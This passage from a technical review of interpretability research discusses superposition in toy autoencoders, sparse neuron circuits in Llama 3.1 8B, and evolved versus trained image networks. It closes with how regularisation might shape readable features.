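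A simplified calculation explains the sequence. In it, all five features are equally important, each has strength 1 when present, every direction has length 1, and b is zero. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the five outputs.

| Arrangement | One feature present | Two present | All five present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions, three features left out | 0.60 | 1.20 | 3 |
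| Two opposite pairs, one feature left out | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Pentagon | 0.19 | 0.94 | 5 |

Representing two features in opposite directions works well when only one is present, but they cancel when both are, as with the neuron that represented dogs as +1 and aeroplanes as −1. Networks therefore tend to represent more features when inputs are sparse than when they are dense.

The pentagon's advantage on single features is tiny in this table, but a negative bias increases it. With b = −0.1 and slightly longer directions to compensate, the pentagon's error falls to 0.12 for one feature and rises to 1.08 for two. This change helps only if single features are common enough. At 80% sparsity, inputs with one feature are twice as common as inputs with two, and at 90% they are 4.5 times as common. Elhage and colleagues saw slight negative biases in their trained pentagons.

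They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator counts how many features share the direction. In the pentagon it is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. In an opposite pair, each gets 1/2. When Elhage and colleagues packed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions like these, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

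The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. Features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. If the network had too few dimensions, it merged two co-occurring features into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, much as an SAE does when its limit on active units is too low.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that superposition can be the better solution in a close variant of this network, whichever optimiser is used. The variant has no bias and uses an odd power, such as t³, in place of the ReLU. The paper measures how far the network reduces the error compared with always outputting zero. If the directions don't overlap, the largest possible reduction grows in proportion to the number of dimensions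 d. With overlap, the cube and very sparse inputs, it grows roughly as d³, so doubling the dimensions multiplies it by about eight instead of two. The proof doesn't show that the best solution is a pentagon or any other regular shape, so the optimiser could still be responsible for those shapes.

### Orderly geometry and unreadable neurons

A hidden layer can be hard to read even when its features are arranged regularly. The toy network's hidden layer is linear, so rotating the pentagon to any angle changes neither WᵀW nor the output. At every angle, two neurons have to represent five features, so both are polysemantic.

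The researchers also chose the features and supplied them as separate inputs, so the experiment shows how a network stores useful features, but not whether a network trained on photographs or text would learn features that people recognise. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy network.

They tested readability more directly by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. They noted that an L1 penalty on activity was another way to make the neuron directions special, but chose the activation function because it is closer to real networks. With ten features and five neurons, the results depended on how often each feature was present:

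| Inputs containing each feature | Neurons in the best network |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | All five represent one feature each |
| About 20–50% | Three represent one feature each, and two share three features |
| 5–8% | All five represent several features |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so the last code can represent all ten features. Each neuron belongs to four pairs and therefore responds to four features.

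The first row shows that features can get their own neurons without a penalty. But those networks represented only five of the ten features, and their neurons became less readable as the inputs became sparser. Limiting the number of active neurons in a wide layer has the opposite effect. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each result and showed the one with the lowest loss, so a single run might look less tidy.

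The task can matter as much as the data. A network does not need a hidden ReLU to reconstruct its input, and Elhage and colleagues found that training tended to avoid the ReLU's effect, for example by keeping the neurons in the range where they behave linearly. They therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each input, which it can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six hidden neurons, every input got one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values. These readable units appeared with no penalty in the loss when the task needed the activation function and the network had enough neurons.

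### Neurons in an ordinary language model

Real language models have far more features than neurons, so based on the toy results, most of their neurons should be polysemantic. Researchers have usually assumed that tracing a behaviour through such a model requires an SAE. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* using Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained without a penalty to make its neurons interpretable.

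Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, and took 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences from each to choose the circuit and 40 more to test it. The comparison had three steps:

1. Score every unit by its estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb.
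2. Keep the k units with the highest scores and fix all the others at their average activations.
3. Repeat this for different values of k, once with neurons as the units and once with SAE features.

Arora and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this gap falls to 0 when every unit is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If fixing only the circuit's units leaves a gap of 0.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it is enough to produce the behaviour and nothing outside it can replace it.

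About 200 of the roughly 460,000 neurons in the model's MLP layers gave nearly perfect values on both measures. The paper's summary gives the order of magnitude, about 100. These figures count a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. The SAE circuits were no sparser.

Two choices closed the gap in sparsity between neurons and SAE features. The first was to use the activations inside the MLP as neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the MLP layer's output, but no activation function acts on those numbers one at a time, so their axes are as arbitrary as those of a linear layer. The second was to score units with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value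 on the paired sentence and averages the slope of the output. It still left neurons somewhat less sparse than SAE features. RelP, which closed the remaining gap, holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values, so that the effect of each unit can be calculated in a single backward pass. Both methods are used only to choose the units, and the tests run on the original model.

This is good evidence that the neuron basis is special in an ordinary language model. If features lay in random directions relative to the neurons, a few hundred neurons should not be enough. The selection method can also less easily produce a spurious circuit than the pruning in the sparse-weight experiments, because it ranks units by a fixed score instead of optimising which combination to keep.

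However, a sparse circuit need not consist of readable neurons. A neuron could be essential for verb agreement and also respond to chemistry and French, and a test using only agreement sentences would never reveal this. In the Sparse Transformer study, neurons in dense models had AutoInterp scores only modestly above chance. Matching SAEs also means less if SAE features are themselves mixed or incomplete. The connections between neurons remain hard to follow too. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, whereas the circuit for closing a string in a sparse-weight model had nine connections.

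Arora and colleagues looked at meaning more closely in a second task, where the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. These interventions show that some neurons have roles a person can understand, but not how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose the 23 by hand and left out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

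They suggest that newer architectures favour sparse neurons because gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of hidden values together, may let a layer hold more features without losing sparsity. This would support the opposing view, but they did not compare models trained with and without the gates.

### The same picture from two different networks

A study of much smaller networks suggests the opposite. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same output but have very different hidden layers. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and plotting a hidden neuron's value at every pixel produces an image of everything that neuron computes.

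The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor chose favourites from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm slightly changed the networks that generated those favourites to make the next 15. The networks started small and gained neurons and connections over many generations, with no target picture. One lineage produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, gave a copy of that architecture random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

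The two skulls look the same. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a weight there distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because those computations interfere with unrelated ones.

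They varied several settings to test the result:

- **Picture.** A butterfly and an apple gave the same contrast as the skull.
- **Activation functions.** The evolved networks mix functions such as sines and bell curves. Trained networks that used only ReLUs were also disordered.
- **Architecture.** On the original evolved wiring, before its conversion into layers, gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull in all three attempts.
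- **Basis.** The order might have been present in directions other than the neurons. Looking along principal components made the trained network slightly tidier, and changing weights in random directions still broke the symmetry.

The experiments did not vary any regulariser. The training description lists a squared-error loss, 100,000 updates and a learning rate, but no penalty, and the paper mentions carefully chosen regularisation only as a possible remedy. Each update also used all 65,536 pixels, so there was not even noise from small batches. Gradient descent therefore produced the disorder in these networks with very little regularisation, and nobody knows whether weight decay or an L1 penalty would have reduced it.

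The comparison gives evidence both for and against the opposing view. The trained networks show that fitting the output perfectly doesn't guarantee meaningful hidden features. But the evolved networks had meaningful features without an explicit penalty either, so something else favoured order. The visitors may have preferred symmetrical pictures, and once a network had a symmetrical pattern, its descendants could build on it. Growth from small networks may have helped too. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the original network. They take this as a hint that searching without a target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

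The task limits how far the results generalise. Training a network on one skull doesn't push it to learn what skulls have in common, since storing each half separately fits the data equally well. Kumar and colleagues recognise that training on thousands of skulls with different mouths might make a shared representation more useful. They also judged the hidden layers by eye, although they published every weight change so that others could check the selection.

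For large models, they offer mostly examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added pencils and pens correctly but failed with chickens and ducks, a mistake GPT-4 did not make. Such examples are weak evidence in either direction, because the skulls show that a network's internal order cannot be inferred from its output.

### Why "unregularised" seldom describes these networks

Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which they add for stability or accuracy rather than to make neurons readable. Arora and colleagues don't discuss its role. Llama's readable neurons can therefore show that a penalty *aimed at meaning* is unnecessary, but not that meaningful features would have emerged with no penalty at all. Weight decay may have mattered, since in the grokking experiments it sometimes determined whether a network learned a general solution.

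Even without weight decay, the optimiser would favour some solutions over others, an effect called implicit regularisation. Suppose a model has two weights and the data require only that w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data perfectly. If the model is trained with squared error and no penalty, the training method determines which pair it reaches.

| Method | Solution |
|---|---|
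| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) |
| Equal steps in both weights from (0, 0), a simplified form of Adam | (1.67, 1.67) |

The first solution has the smallest possible sum of squares, so a very weak L2 penalty would give the same one. None of the methods reaches (0, 2.5), which also fits and has only one nonzero weight. In a deep network, each method's bias towards particular solutions is much harder to work out, but it can interact with explicit penalties. For example, Adam and AdamW gave different degrees of neural collapse.

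This confound matters least for the toy autoencoders, where superposition has the lowest loss and an optimiser only has to find it. It matters a great deal for the skulls, since both networks fit the picture and we cannot tell them apart by their loss. Arora and colleagues studied a finished Llama model, so we cannot separate the effects of the data, the architecture, the optimiser and weight decay.

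### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trains otherwise identical networks with and without regularisers and then checks what their features mean. For language models, such an experiment would keep the architecture, data and data order fixed and vary weight decay from zero upwards. A second set of models would add an activity penalty at each level of weight decay. Repeating the grid with plain gradient descent and with Adam would help separate the effects of explicit penalties from those of the optimiser itself, and using several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The Sparse Transformer grid comes closest, but it varied only the width and the limit on active neurons, and it used a single seed.

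The models would also have to predict text about equally well. Otherwise a model without decay might have less readable features simply because it had learned less. It might need a different learning rate or more training to catch up.

Researchers would need to score neurons, search every model for meaningful directions using the same SAE or transcoder settings, and include random networks as a control. If neurons were equally readable at every level of weight decay, their readability would come mostly from the data and architecture. If neuron readability changed with decay but the directions stayed the same, regularisation would mainly be making existing features easier to find. If the directions disappeared as well, regularisation would be helping to create the features.

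A version with pictures would take far fewer resources. One could retrain the skull network with L1, L2 and noise, and measure how closely the left half of each neuron's image mirrors the right. Training on many different skulls, with and without these penalties, would then show whether more varied data has the same effect as the penalties.
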